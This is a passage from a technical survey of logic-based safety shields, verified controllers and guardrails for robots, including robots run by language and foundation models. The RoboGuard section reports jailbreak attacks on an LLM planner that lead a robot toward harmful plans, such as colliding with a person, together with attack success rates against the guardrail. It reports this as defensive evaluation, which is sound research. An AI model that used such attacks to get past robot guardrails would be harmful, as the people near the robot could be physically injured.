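The software first combines a finite model of the robot with an automaton for the safety rule, as a planner does when it builds a product automaton. For the rule "no ward before the pharmacy", the automaton records whether the robot has visited the pharmacy, so the shield can block the ward before that visit and permit it afterwards.

The software then looks for the states from which the robot can obey the rule forever. This is a simple case of the games in reactive synthesis. It starts with the set S of all states in which the robot has not broken the rule, and repeats

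S ← {s in S : some action leads from s only to states in S}

until nothing changes. In each remaining state, the shield permits exactly those actions whose every possible outcome is in S. At least one such action always exists, so the robot can't reach a state where the shield has nothing to offer.

Suppose the delivery robot is driving towards the top step of the stairwell. Its state is (d, v), where d is the number of free cells ahead and v is its speed, 0, 1 or 2 cells per step. In each step it can change v by at most one, and it then moves v cells.

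In the state (0, 2) the robot is still on the corridor floor, but it is already lost. Even if it brakes to speed 1, it moves one more cell and falls. The first round removes this state, and the second finds nothing more to remove, because the robot can stop in time from every other state. The shield then permits these speeds for the next step:

| Free cells ahead | Present speed 0 | Present speed 1 | Present speed 2 |
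|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none (already lost) |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 3 or more | 0 or 1 | 0, 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |

A robot at speed 1 with two free cells ahead may not accelerate to speed 2. A monitor that checks only the next position would allow this step, because the robot would still be inside the corridor, in its last cell. The shield blocks the step because it leads to (0, 2), where the robot has no free cells ahead and is moving at speed 2.

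The computation takes more rounds for a faster robot. If the robot can also reach speed 3, the state (2, 3) stays in S after the first round, because braking leads to (0, 2), which is still in S at that point. The second round removes (2, 3). In general, a robot at speed v needs v(v − 1)/2 free cells, which is the braking distance again, in cells instead of metres.

For a safety rule, this shield is also the most permissive one, because it blocks only actions that could lead to a state from which no controller can guarantee the rule. Liveness rules have no most permissive shield, because a shield that always allows one more step of waiting lets the robot wait forever.

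The computation does not determine which permitted action should replace a blocked one. Corsi and colleagues choose the one closest to the controller's proposal, but note that this may be a poor choice in the long run and that finding the best replacement is an open problem.

### Training with a shield in place

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought shields into training. The shield can either give the learning program a list of safe actions before each decision, or check the action the program chooses and correct it only if it would violate the specification. Either way, the shield can keep the robot off the stairs from the first trial, when the controller is still acting almost at random.

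Alshiekh and colleagues also discuss the conditions a shield must meet for the learning algorithm to still converge. One difficulty is that a shield's decisions can depend on past events. If the shield blocks the ward before the pharmacy visit and permits it afterwards, the same command has different effects even when the controller's inputs are the same. Adding the automaton's state to those inputs removes the ambiguity.

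A controller trained with a shield may never learn to avoid the stairwell by itself, because it has never fallen, so the hospital has to keep the shield after training. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, presented the approach to a general computing audience in 2025.

### Obstacles that appear while the robot drives

A shield computed in advance is valid for only one map. If somebody leaves a bed in the corridor, the software has to compute a new shield. Corsi and colleagues study a robot that detects obstacles only within a small square around it. On the coarsest of their three grids, the square has 20 × 20 = 400 cells, each free or occupied, so preparing a shield for every arrangement would mean solving 2⁴⁰⁰ problems.

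They prepare only 400 shields, each for a single occupied cell. While the robot drives, the software takes the shields for the cells that are actually occupied and keeps the actions that all of them permit. Some of these actions can still lead to a dead end. Suppose there is one obstacle ahead on the left and another ahead on the right. The left obstacle's shield permits driving forward because the robot can still swerve right, and the right obstacle's shield permits it because the robot can still swerve left. After driving forward, the robot can do neither. The software therefore repeats the computation of S on the remaining actions, which removes such dead ends. This is faster than starting again because most unsafe actions have already been removed.

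The robot also has to be safe from obstacles just outside its view. Corsi and colleagues treat the edge of the visible square as a wall, so the shield permits only actions after which the robot could stay inside the square forever. When the square moves with the robot, a newly visible obstacle may leave the new shield without any permitted action. The robot then keeps using the old shield until a new one permits an action. Corsi and colleagues prove that this is safe if all obstacles stand still.

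Corsi and colleagues simulated a vehicle, modeled by its position and heading, on 70 randomly generated tasks for each grid. Preparing the shields took about 3 minutes for the coarsest grid and 19 for the finest. Adapting them took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, up to five times faster than computing a new shield. No run violated the rule, which they call unsurprising because the shields are correct by construction. The adaptation time is a more serious test, because the vehicle's model has a time step of 0.1 seconds and a computation that takes seconds would be too slow for a real robot making decisions at that rate.

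*Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) saves work in another way, by analysing only the states the robot could reach soon. Corsi and colleagues object that such methods' guarantees hold for only a fixed number of steps.

### Shields that permit some risk

On a wet floor, almost every movement near the stairwell has a small chance of ending in a fall. An ordinary shield blocks them, however small the chance, if a safer alternative exists. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues addressed this in 2020 with probabilistic shields. Their model is a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities.

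Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, give the condition as follows. Let V(s) be the lowest probability of ever breaking the rule that any controller can achieve from state s, and let Q(s, a) be the lowest it can achieve if it takes action a first. The shield permits a if

δ · Q(s, a) ≤ V(s)

for a chosen number δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one.

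The shield limits the risk of each decision but not the total risk. Suppose the robot has to cross ten wet patches, with a 1% chance of falling at each one if it drives slowly and a 2% chance if it drives fast. With δ = 0.5, the shield permits it to drive fast every time. The total risk is 9.6% if it always drives slowly and 18.3% if it always drives fast. If the staff accept at most 10%, this shield doesn't enforce their limit. If some action carries no risk, V(s) is zero, so the shield blocks every risky action for any positive δ.

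Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can always enforce a limit on total risk without ever interfering with a controller that would have respected it. Suppose the limit is 5%, and a lift takes the robot to the first or second floor with equal probability. Each floor has a shortcut with a 10% risk. A controller that would take the shortcut on only one floor has a total risk of 5%, while one that would take it on both has a total risk of 10%. When the robot arrives on the first floor and the controller proposes the shortcut, the shield should allow it only if the controller would not have taken the shortcut on the second floor too, which the shield can't observe.

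A shield designed for the best case on the other floor permits both shortcuts, and the total can then reach 10%, while one designed for the worst case permits neither. In the experiments of Heck and colleagues, a worst-case shield permitted the same actions as an ordinary one.

Their alternative is to decide in advance where the robot may take risks. The software adds the controller's logged decisions to the permitted set one at a time. After each addition, it computes the total risk of the worst controller the set allows, and removes the decision if that risk exceeds the limit. If the first-floor shortcut comes first in the log, the shield permits it and blocks the other. The software can also extend the set while the robot is in service, but only between runs. If it decided when the robot arrived, it would permit the shortcut on whichever floor the robot reached, and the total risk would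 again be 10%.

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on a slippery corridor, a power-management task and two drone deliveries. The table shows their results for controllers that maximise reward and disregard safety, with a limit of 20%. Each cell gives the total risk, then the share of the controller's actions that the shield permitted. The δ-shield here is a variant that limits the difference between the risks instead of their ratio.

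| Task (states in the model) | No shield | Ordinary shield | δ-shield | Shield built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor (15) | 12.5% | 0%; 2% | 12.5%; 74% | 12.5%; 97% |
| Power management (797) | 47.9% | 0%; 77% | 47.9%; 100% | 9.7%; 91% |
| Small drone task (1,859) | 24.0% | 0%; 21% | 24.0%; 100% | 20.0%; 66% |
| Large drone task (87,000) | 91.2% | 0%; 16% | 13.9%; 92% | 20.0%; 74% |

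The corridor controller was within the limit without a shield, yet the ordinary shield blocked 98% of its actions. In the next two tasks, the δ-shield blocked nothing and the risk stayed above 20%. In the large drone task, the δ-shield had lower risk and blocked fewer actions than the new shield, but an engineer would have to analyse each controller to find that out. The share of permitted actions only roughly measures how much a shield hinders the task, since the task may depend on a single blocked action.

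The new shields need more computation because they depend on the robot's history. In most tests, the shield came close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 construction steps. It then processed more than 1,500 queries per second and needed less than 500 MB of memory.

### Rewarding obedience

An engineer can also write the rule into the reward, so that the controller learns to follow it. STL robustness is a natural candidate for the reward, but it depends on the whole run, while standard learning algorithms assume that the reward depends only on the present state. For example, two robots may be in identical states in the corridor after 50 seconds, but their robustness differs because only one has been to the pharmacy.

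A reward machine solves this problem with an automaton that records progress on the rule, gives the record to the controller as an additional input, and computes the reward from it. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai construct one for STL in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026). For a rule such as "after every visit to the pharmacy, be back in the corridor within 30 seconds", its automaton keeps a separate clock for each deadline still running. A position near the edge of a region counts as only partly inside, which encourages the controller to keep a margin.

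At each step, the controller receives a reward of up to a fixed amount r, depending on how much of the list is in an accepting state. Later rewards count for less, so that a full reward at every step adds up to 1. For example, with r = 0.1 and a discount of 0.9 per step, the sum is 0.1 · (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 1. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a controller whose expected total is exactly 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. The theorem does not cover a controller whose expected total is 0.99, and training is not guaranteed to reach 1.

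They tested the method in simulation on a cart with a pole, three robot arms and a robotic hand. The cart, arm or hand had to reach a zone on one side and later a zone on the other, without ever going beyond the outer limits. A harder version also required it to return to the middle within 30 steps of every visit to either zone. For comparison, they trained controllers on robustness alone and gave them up to 500 past observations or a network with its own memory. On the easier version, the controllers with the reward machine quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 1 in most environments. On the harder version, the other controllers did much worse, while those with the reward machine still satisfied the rule in all or nearly all test runs.

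Each of these rates comes from 100 test runs per trained controller, so even if all 100 succeed, a failure rate of up to about 3% is still plausible. The list of clocks has a fixed length, 50 entries in these tests, and a rule that starts many deadlines at once can fill it. The controllers learned the outer limits by crossing them, which is harmless in simulation. A shield could enforce those limits while the controller learns from the reward to meet the deadlines.

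### Proving the network itself

Closed-loop verification tries to prove that one network, connected to a model of one robot, obeys the rule. A common method starts with a set of possible states, computes bounds on the network's output for the whole set, and uses the equations of motion to bound the next states. It repeats this at each time step and checks whether the bounds ever include a forbidden state.

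The bounds can grow even when the robot's behaviour is harmless. Suppose a robot is between 1.0 and 1.2 m from a wall, and its network sets the speed in metres per second to the distance in metres minus 0.7. After one second, the robot is 0.7 m from the wall wherever it started. But if the software records only that the speed is between 0.3 and 0.5 m/s, it calculates a distance between 0.5 and 0.9 m. Over many steps, such errors can accumulate until the bounds include the wall. More precise methods track how the speed depends on the distance, which takes more computation.

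Network size adds to the difficulty. In a common type of network, each neuron outputs either zero or a linear function of its inputs, so a network with n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of these cases to examine. In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues used a solver called Reluplex to verify properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 such neurons each. The proof covered the networks' outputs but not the aircraft's motion. In 2019 Ivanov and colleagues published Verisig, which verifies a network together with a hybrid-system model. The controllers that Bozkurt and colleagues trained for their simulated tasks have 512 hidden neurons, and foundation-model policies have billions of parameters. In 2025 Corsi and colleagues still judged that most methods fail either on size or on rules without a time limit.

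If such a proof succeeds, the robot needs no component that overrides its controller. But the proof applies only to the version of the network that was verified, and further training invalidates it. A shield remains valid after retraining because its construction doesn't depend on the network.

### A wrong model and an unfinished task

The shield for the stairwell was computed for a robot that always moves exactly as many cells as commanded. Suppose the robot sometimes slides one cell further on a wet floor. With three free cells ahead, the shield permits a robot at speed 1 to accelerate to speed 2. If the robot then slides, it ends up in the lost state (0, 2). A shield computed with sliding in the model permits speed 2 only with at least five free cells ahead. This prevents the fall but also slows the robot down when the floor is dry.

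Heck and colleagues likewise assume that every probability in the model is known. They describe methods that learn or adjust a shield's model from data, but say that combining these methods with their own shields gives a proof only if the model's accuracy is formally guaranteed.

Like the barrier filter behind the trolley, a shield can also leave the robot stuck if it keeps replacing the same blocked action with the same harmless one. Corsi and colleagues report that their simulated vehicle sometimes got stuck and call this a known problem of shielding.

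A shield may also slow a robot without stopping it. Rodríguez and Sánchez simulated four-legged robots following a person's conversational commands, and counted 495 violations without a shield and none with one. In a separate test with odd or vague commands, the shield reduced the average speed setting from 10.95 to 7.08 on a scale from 0 to 15.

Training with the shield can help, because the shield blocks some of the controller's actions during training and the controller can learn a different route. It can't help if the model is so conservative that the shield permits no route to the ward. In that case the engineers have to refine the model, for example by using smaller cells, and recompute the shield.

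## Logical limits on robots run by language and foundation models, 2023 to 2026

Reinforcement learning usually produces a controller for one task, and the engineers who build its shield know that task. Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly run robots on foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on text, images or recordings of robots at work. These models accept open-ended instructions, so a nurse can ask a robot to bring something cold to the ward even though no programmer has specified the rooms, objects and movements involved. The models also contain no explicit rules that an engineer could read to check whether the robot will avoid the stairwell.

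Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe several roles for foundation models in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*. A language model used as a planner turns an instruction into a list of skills, such as driving to a place or grasping an object, which conventional software carries out. A vision-language-action model used as a policy maps camera images and the instruction directly to the robot's movements. Logic can therefore constrain the plan, a single command, the probabilities from which a policy draws its next action, or the movement itself.

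### Checking a plan step by step

The easiest way to give a language model a rule is to write it into the prompt. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2024) compared this with enforcing the rule from outside the model. In its system, a designer writes each prohibition in English, a language model translates it into LTL, and an expert checks the formula. Software then joins the formulas with "and" and converts the result into an automaton. The planner, GPT-4, proposes one action at a time, and the software allows it only if the automaton can still reach an accepting state afterwards.

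If the rule is ¬ward U pharmacy and the planner proposes driving straight to the ward, the software removes that action, and a language model explains the violation to the planner so that it does not propose the same action again. Only the automaton determines what counts as a violation, so a bad explanation can waste an attempt but cannot let a forbidden action through.

Yang and colleagues tested the system on 20 household tasks in the simulator VirtualHome, with up to five rules per task. One set of rules covered only the order in which the robot entered rooms. The other also covered objects, such as closing the fridge after opening it.

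| Planner | Room rules: task success | Room rules: runs without violation | Object rules: task success | Object rules: runs without violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not told the rules | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Rules in the prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Rules in the prompt, reworded by experts | 100% | 54% | 96% | 62% |
| Safety chip, formulas unchecked | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety chip, formulas checked by experts | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

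The last two rows use the same enforcement, so the difference between them comes from mistranslated rules. On a real four-legged Spot robot, the researchers applied up to ten rules to each of two tasks. With the rules in the prompt, the planner obeyed them in 75% of the runs with fewer than five rules and in none of the runs with more than five. With checked formulas, the safety chip prevented every violation. When the rules contradicted the task, the chip stopped the robot, while the other planners attempted the task anyway.

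Models newer than GPT-4 have not removed the problem. In *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026), giving an agent ready-made skills raised its task success without making it safer. The least safe combination in the comparison was GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of 2026, given those skills and a safety rule stated only in words.

The safety chip's guarantee depends on the software always having correct information about which propositions are true and what each action will do. In VirtualHome, the simulator supplied this information. The check also looks only for a path through the automaton, without testing whether the robot can physically follow it. For example, if the robot must close the medicine fridge after opening it, the automaton can always reach acceptance through "fridge closed", so the check passes even when the robot's battery will run out first. A shield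 would catch this if its model included the battery.

### Rules written for the scene at hand

An expert can check five formulas in advance, but a robot that maps a building as it drives may need new ones in every room. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) let a second language model write them on the spot. The designer of their system, RoboGuard, supplies only general rules in English, such as not harming anyone, and a list of the robot's functions. While the robot drives, its mapping software builds a graph of regions and objects. The second model applies each general rule to this graph, reasoning step by step. If somebody is standing in region 2, the result might be

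G ¬goto(region_2).

The second model does not receive the user's instructions, so a user who manipulates the planner into proposing something dangerous cannot directly manipulate the guardrail into permitting it. Software joins the new formulas into one, φ_safe, and runs the planner's list of actions through that formula's automaton. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the robot carries out the plan unchanged. Otherwise, control synthesis generates a replacement from φ_safe. The technique behind this step looks for a plan that departs from the user's wishes as little as possible, but Ravichandran and colleagues simplify it to a choice between the proposed plan and the safety formula.

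They tested RoboGuard mainly against deliberate misuse, because a manipulated planner reliably proposes harmful plans. The tests covered seven kinds of harmful behaviour in simulated indoor and outdoor scenes, with 210 trials for each type of attack:

| Test | Harmful plans carried out without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Strongest attack, prepared against the planner alone | 92.3% | 2.3% |
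| Attack adapted to the guardrail's visible behaviour | not applicable | 2.5% |
| Attack with full view of the guardrail's internal state | not applicable | 5.2% |

The second row shows the paper's headline result, a fall from over 90% to under 2.5%. An attacker who knows the guardrail well succeeds about twice as often. RoboGuard stopped none of the harmless tasks. On a real wheeled robot, the strongest attack succeeded with all 35 harmful requests when RoboGuard was off and with none when it was on. With so few trials, RoboGuard's true failure rate could plausibly still be as high as about 8%.

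Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the synthesis stage always returns a plan that satisfies φ_safe, whatever the planner proposed. The remaining failures therefore come from the language model that writes φ_safe, which the theorem does not cover. The model sometimes missed rules that involve time, or failed to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. Removing its step-by-step reasoning raised the success rate of attacks in the office building from 4.3% to 12.8%.

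RoboGuard also depends on the map. In one demonstration, the user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained nobody at first, so RoboGuard allowed the robot to search. Once the mapping software added a person, the second model wrote a rule that kept the robot away. If the software had overlooked the person, RoboGuard would have had no such rule to enforce.

*RoboSafe* (2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, replaces LTL with short pieces of Python code. A vision-language model lists the objects in the camera image and their condition, and retrieves similar situations from a memory of safe and risky actions. It then writes yes-or-no tests, called predicates, for the robot's next action. For example, before the robot switches on a microwave, a predicate can check for a metal fork inside. If any predicate detects a risk, the software blocks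 the action.

Other predicates cover the recent past. They come in three forms, each with a rough counterpart in temporal logic:

- A prerequisite must come before a risky action: ¬microwave_on U fork_removed.
- An obligation must follow within a set number of steps: G (stove_on ⇒ F[0,2] stove_off).
- An adjacent action must follow immediately: G (p ⇒ X q).

If the robot is about to violate one of them, RoboSafe inserts the missing action into the plan. In simulated homes with three different planners, risks occurred 36.8% less often with RoboSafe than with the leading alternatives, and task performance was almost unchanged. The researchers also tried it on real robot arms.

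The Python interpreter evaluates each predicate exactly, but the same vision-language model writes the predicate and supplies the facts it is evaluated on. If the model overlooks the fork, the predicate does not flag a risk and the microwave starts. RoboSafe adds a new predicate to its memory only if the code runs without errors, which does not show that the predicate is correct.

### Commands for a four-legged robot

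SafeTap, the shield that Rodríguez and Sánchez built for four-legged robots, corrects one command at a time, while a person or a language model does the planning. A separate language model translates each command, such as "trot slowly and turn left", into a bitvector, a fixed-length row of zeros and ones. Seventeen bits describe the command, including the gait, the feet on the ground and a speed from 0 to 15. Another 20 bits describe the surroundings, including the terrain, slope, obstacles and battery level.

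Bitvectors add arithmetic to LTL. One of the shield's rules is

G (terrain = slippery ⇒ speed ≤ 3).

Plain LTL has only true-or-false propositions, so an engineer would have to write every numerical comparison in terms of individual bits. This is easy for speed ≤ 3, because the two highest of the four speed bits must be zero. It is harder for the assumption that the slope, a five-bit number, changes by at most 2 from one step to the next, because the formula has to separate the 154 pairs of old and new slope that meet this condition from the other 870. With bitvectors, the engineer can write the condition as a single inequality.

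The 37 bits allow about 137 billion combinations. Because this number is finite, a program can in principle always decide whether a shield exists, but there are far too many combinations to check one by one. Reactive synthesis modulo theories, the method behind SafeTap, instead works with the comparisons that appear in the rules. If the rules compare the speed only with 3 and 10, the 16 speeds fall into three groups. A solver for bitvector arithmetic determines which comparisons can be true together, and an ordinary synthesis tool solves the resulting game. When the shield has to correct a command at run time, another function computes a concrete replacement, such as speed 3.

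All this happens before the robot starts. While it walks, the shield looks up the current state in a table, which takes an average of 0.095 ms of each 20 ms control cycle. Rodríguez and Sánchez also report 3.6 ms for the translation from language. That is surprisingly fast for a large language model, so the shield's time is the more useful figure for planning a real robot.

The simulations covered 120 scenarios of 1,000 steps on each of four robots. Without the shield, a language model that planned by itself caused 560 violations, 65 more than a person's commands did. When the planner also received explanations of the shield's corrections, its violations fell to 356. With the shield on, there were no violations in these settings either. This is expected because the simulation counts violations of the same formulas that the shield enforces, using the same 20 bits. On a real robot, a classifier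 would have to set the terrain bits, and if it labelled wet tiles as flat, the shield would permit full speed.

### Changing the odds of an action

Some policies choose from a fixed list of movements. At each step, the network scores every movement, and a function called softmax converts each score z into a probability proportional to e^z. In *Constrained Decoding for Robotics Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues (2025) change the scores before the robot draws its next movement. They presented the method as *SafeDec* at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

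A simple motion model predicts the next position for every movement. The hard variant checks this position against an STL rule and sets the score of any movement that breaks the rule to −∞, which makes its probability zero. The soft variant computes the robustness r of the predicted position and adds β · e^(αr) to the movement's score, where α and β are constants.

Suppose the robot is 10 cm from a forbidden zone, and a forward step of 20 cm would take it 10 cm inside. Turning leaves it where it is. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, α = 10 per metre and β = 1, the probabilities are:

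| Movement | Robustness | Original | Hard masking | Soft reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | −0.1 m | 67% | 0% | 16% |
| Turn left | 0.1 m | 24% | 73% | 61% |
| Turn right | 0.1 m | 9% | 27% | 23% |

Kapoor and colleagues deliberately accepted the soft variant's remaining risk. Hard masking rules out movements that look unsafe, but if the motion model is slightly wrong, one of those movements may be the one that gets the robot out of danger.

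They tested both variants with three pretrained navigation policies in simulated homes, using instructions such as "find a mug". One rule banned the robot from randomly placed zones of 1 m², and the other confined it to certain rooms. For comparison, a simple filter made the robot turn in place whenever it predicted a violation. Each cell gives the share of runs that broke the rule, then the share that completed the task, over 200 runs:

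| Method | SPOC, zones | Flare, zones | PoliFormer, zones | SPOC, rooms | Flare, rooms | PoliFormer, rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 28%; 82.5% | 24.5%; 82% | 23%; 82.5% | 22%; 81.5% | 32%; 81% | 27%; 81.5% |
| Simple filter | 0%; 72% | 0%; 78.5% | 0%; 75.5% | 0%; 72% | 0%; 66.5% | 0%; 67.5% |
| Hard masking | 0%; 72.5% | 0%; 81% | 0%; 78.5% | 0%; 76.5% | 0%; 67.5% | 0%; 72.5% |
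| Soft reweighting | 7%; 76% | 17%; 82.5% | 12.5%; 83.5% | 4.5%; 80% | 20%; 71.5% | 14.5%; 77.5% |

Hard masking completed 0.5 to 5 percentage points more tasks than the filter in all six comparisons, though each difference is small for 200 runs. This is probably because masking keeps the network's ranking of the safe movements, while the filter does not use it. Soft reweighting recovered more of the lost task success, but with Flare the robot still broke the room rule in one run out of five. A hospital could accept that rate for a preference, such as staying off a freshly polished floor, but not for a rule about the stairwell.

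### How far "provably" reaches

Kapoor and colleagues say that the generated actions "provably satisfy STL specifications under assumed dynamics". Their motion model treats the robot as a unicycle that carries out every movement exactly. To test this assumption, they added random errors of about 1 cm and 1° to each step. Rule satisfaction fell slightly with all three policies.

As with barrier functions, a safety margin restores the proof if the error has a known limit, for example 3 cm per step. But random errors may have no limit. If the error towards the zone follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm, a step planned to end exactly at the 3 cm margin has a 0.13% chance of crossing the boundary. Over 100 such steps, the chance of at least one violation is about 13%. A "provably" safe robot then has only a calculated probability of staying out of the zone, and that probability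 is correct only if the error follows the bell curve.

Even with a perfect model, masking can leave a robot with no safe action. This does not happen in Kapoor and colleagues' tests because their robot has no momentum. When it is outside a forbidden zone, it can turn in place and stay outside, so the mask always leaves at least one movement available. But if a robot needs distance to brake, a one-step check can let it accelerate until it cannot stop in time, as in the stairwell example. Once every movement would take it over the edge, the mask sets all the scores to −∞ and leaves no action to choose.

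Deadlines cause the same problem on a longer timescale. The rule "reach the charger within 60 steps" can't be broken before the last step, so a one-step mask would let the robot wander until step 59, even if that left it too far from the charger to reach it in one more move.

Yüksel and Aksaray (2026), in *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, solve this with a backup policy whose only purpose is to satisfy the timed rule. At each step, the software tries every movement in simulation and lets the backup policy control the rest of the run. It keeps the movement only if the complete run satisfies the rule. If S is the set of movements that pass, each of them gets the new probability

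p_new(a) = p(a) / (sum of p over S),

where p is the network's own probability. All other movements get zero. Among the distributions that use only movements in S, this one is closest to the network's own by a standard measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

Suppose the robot is facing the charger from 4 m away, which is 20 forward steps of 20 cm, and has 22 steps left. It may still take one step back, because it would then need 21 steps and have 21 left. If it has only 21 steps left at 4 m, the software removes the step back, since the robot would then need 21 steps and have only 20. The software also removes any turn, because turning back would take another step.

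The proof that S is never empty assumes that the motion model is exact and that the backup policy can satisfy the rule from the starting state. After the robot takes any movement from S, the backup policy can still satisfy the rule from the next state, so the backup policy's own next movement is in S at the following step. The same argument applies at each step until the robot has satisfied the rule. If the real robot drifts from the prediction and S becomes empty, the software hands control to the backup policy, but without a guarantee that the robot will satisfy the rule.

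In the main experiment, the user told the robot to find a laptop, while the rule required it to visit three regions within 180 steps and stay out of forbidden ones. Yüksel and Aksaray trained two backup policies with different methods and ran each combination 200 times in a simulated house:

| Control | Rule satisfied | Laptop found: SPOC | Laptop found: PoliFormer | Laptop found: FLaRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
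| Network alone | 0% | 81.5% | 100% | 100% |
| With the "funnel" backup policy | 100% | 71.5% | 97.5% | 99% |
| With the "TGPO" backup policy | 100% | 59% | 85% | 95.5% |

The zeros in the first row reveal little about the networks, which had no information about the three regions. In the last two rows, both backup policies give the same guarantee, but TGPO reduces task success more. Yüksel and Aksaray suggest that this is because fewer movements pass TGPO's test. For example, if a backup policy takes a long route to the charger, the software has to interrupt the search for the laptop earlier than necessary.

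A new rule requires retraining these two backup policies, but not the foundation model. The method also requires a known floor plan in which nothing moves. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a similar idea for vision-language-action policies, which is to decode for feasible futures.

### Filters for continuous movements

Masking works only when the robot chooses from a finite list of movements. Many vision-language-action models produce continuous commands for an arm, often several at a time. For these models, researchers place a barrier filter between the network and the motors. The filter changes each command only as much as needed to satisfy the barrier condition. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes one filter that prevents collisions and another that enforces rules about the meaning of a scene. Neither filter alters the network.

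The real-robot tests in *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) show why the filter has to fit the network. The policy predicts a chunk, a short sequence of actions that belong together, and correcting the actions one by one does not suit it well. The filter therefore solves a single optimisation problem for the whole chunk, with a barrier based on the distance to obstacles. In one test, the filtered arm went around a bottle and completed its task. The standard filter on which this one is based includes a slack variable, so, like Morton and Pavone's filter, it can violate the barrier condition and does not guarantee safety.

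A robot arm's elbow can still hit a bottle that its gripper avoids. Two papers from September 2026 address this problem. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* covers several segments of the arm, and *VLPSA* aims to cover the full body.

The correction can also happen while the network is still computing the action. In flow matching, a common way to generate actions, the network starts from random numbers and turns them into a movement in small steps. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) applies the barrier constraints during these steps, much as SafeDec changes the scores before the robot selects an action.

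All these filters need a formula for the hazard, which exists for distance to a bottle but not for spilling from an open bag. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) uses a filter that works on a learned representation of camera images. An earlier version of this kind of filter prevented the spill but also stopped the robot from lifting the bag. Its training data labelled situations only as safe or unsafe, so its output did not show which actions were safer than others until the last moment. The remedy is to train the filter on a quantity that changes smoothly as the danger grows, as STL robustness does.

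### Separate modules that share a camera

Kim and colleagues argue in their position paper, which ICML accepted in 2026, that none of these mechanisms can be enough on its own. They distinguish physical safety, such as avoiding collisions, from whether a decision is safe in its context and whether the robot behaves as people expect. A barrier filter cannot infer that handing somebody a knife may be dangerous. A language model may identify the danger but is too slow to prevent a collision. Training the policy to be safe improves its usual behaviour but provides no safeguard in situations unlike its training data.

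They therefore propose separate guardrails in two layers. One layer monitors perception, planning and control, and estimates risk. The other has one gate that can reject a plan and another that corrects motor commands. Engineers can test and replace each module without retraining the foundation model, and the model cannot bypass the final gate.

Logic checks only the facts it receives, and in most of these systems an unverified network supplies those facts. RoboGuard enforced its formulas correctly and still failed when the language model left something out. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that language-model judges can hallucinate and that plan checkers often assume complete and correct specifications. Their argument for modules shows that each alternative misses some hazards, but it doesn't show that the modules together catch them all.

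A second module helps less if it tends to fail at the same time as the first. If two independent checks each miss one hazard in 20, both will miss the same hazard only one time in 400. But if the plan gate and the motor gate rely on the same camera network, and that network overlooks a patient on the floor, neither gate will stop the robot for the patient. The motor gate could instead measure distances with a laser scanner mounted low enough to detect the patient. It still couldn't identify knives, but it would no longer depend on the camera network.

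## Writing the rules and ranking them when they conflict

A guardrail with perfect sensors still enforces only the formula that somebody wrote. Suppose the staff tell the delivery robot to go to the pharmacy and then to the ward, and they don't want it in the ward without the medicine. An engineer could write this in two ways:

- F (pharmacy ∧ F ward)
- (¬ward U pharmacy) ∧ F ward

Both formulas can be read as "the pharmacy first, then the ward", and a robot that drives to the pharmacy and then to the ward satisfies both. A robot that first passes through the ward with an empty tray, then fetches the medicine and comes back, satisfies only the upper one, because the lower one bans the ward until the robot has visited the pharmacy. A controller synthesised from the upper formula may therefore wake the patients twice, and the proof of its correctness would still be valid. Checking the upper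 formula against recordings of good deliveries would not reveal the mistake, because every run that satisfies the lower formula also satisfies the upper one.

### Fixed sentences, patterns and demonstrations

LTLMoP, which Finucane, Jing and Kress-Gazit presented in 2010, lets users write rules in structured English. It accepts only certain sentence forms and gives each one a single translation into logic, which removes the ambiguity. But users still have to know what each form means. If "visit the ward" is translated as G F ward, the robot must keep returning to the ward forever, even if the user wanted only a single delivery. In 2013 Srinivas and colleagues offered a graphical interface instead of sentences.

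Engineers can also pick from a catalogue of mission patterns, which pairs common requirements with tested formulas. *Correct-by-Construction Design of Contextual Robotic Missions Using Contracts* (2023) cites one for mobile robots that also supports quantitative properties. A catalogue can list the two pharmacy formulas as separate entries, so that the engineer notices there is a choice to make. Patterns need careful reading too. For visits in a fixed order, Tumova and colleagues give a formula that, for the pharmacy, the ward and the kitchen, becomes

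(¬kitchen U ward) ∧ (¬ward U pharmacy).

This fixes the order of the visits but does not require the robot to go to the kitchen, so an engineer who wants that visit must add F kitchen.

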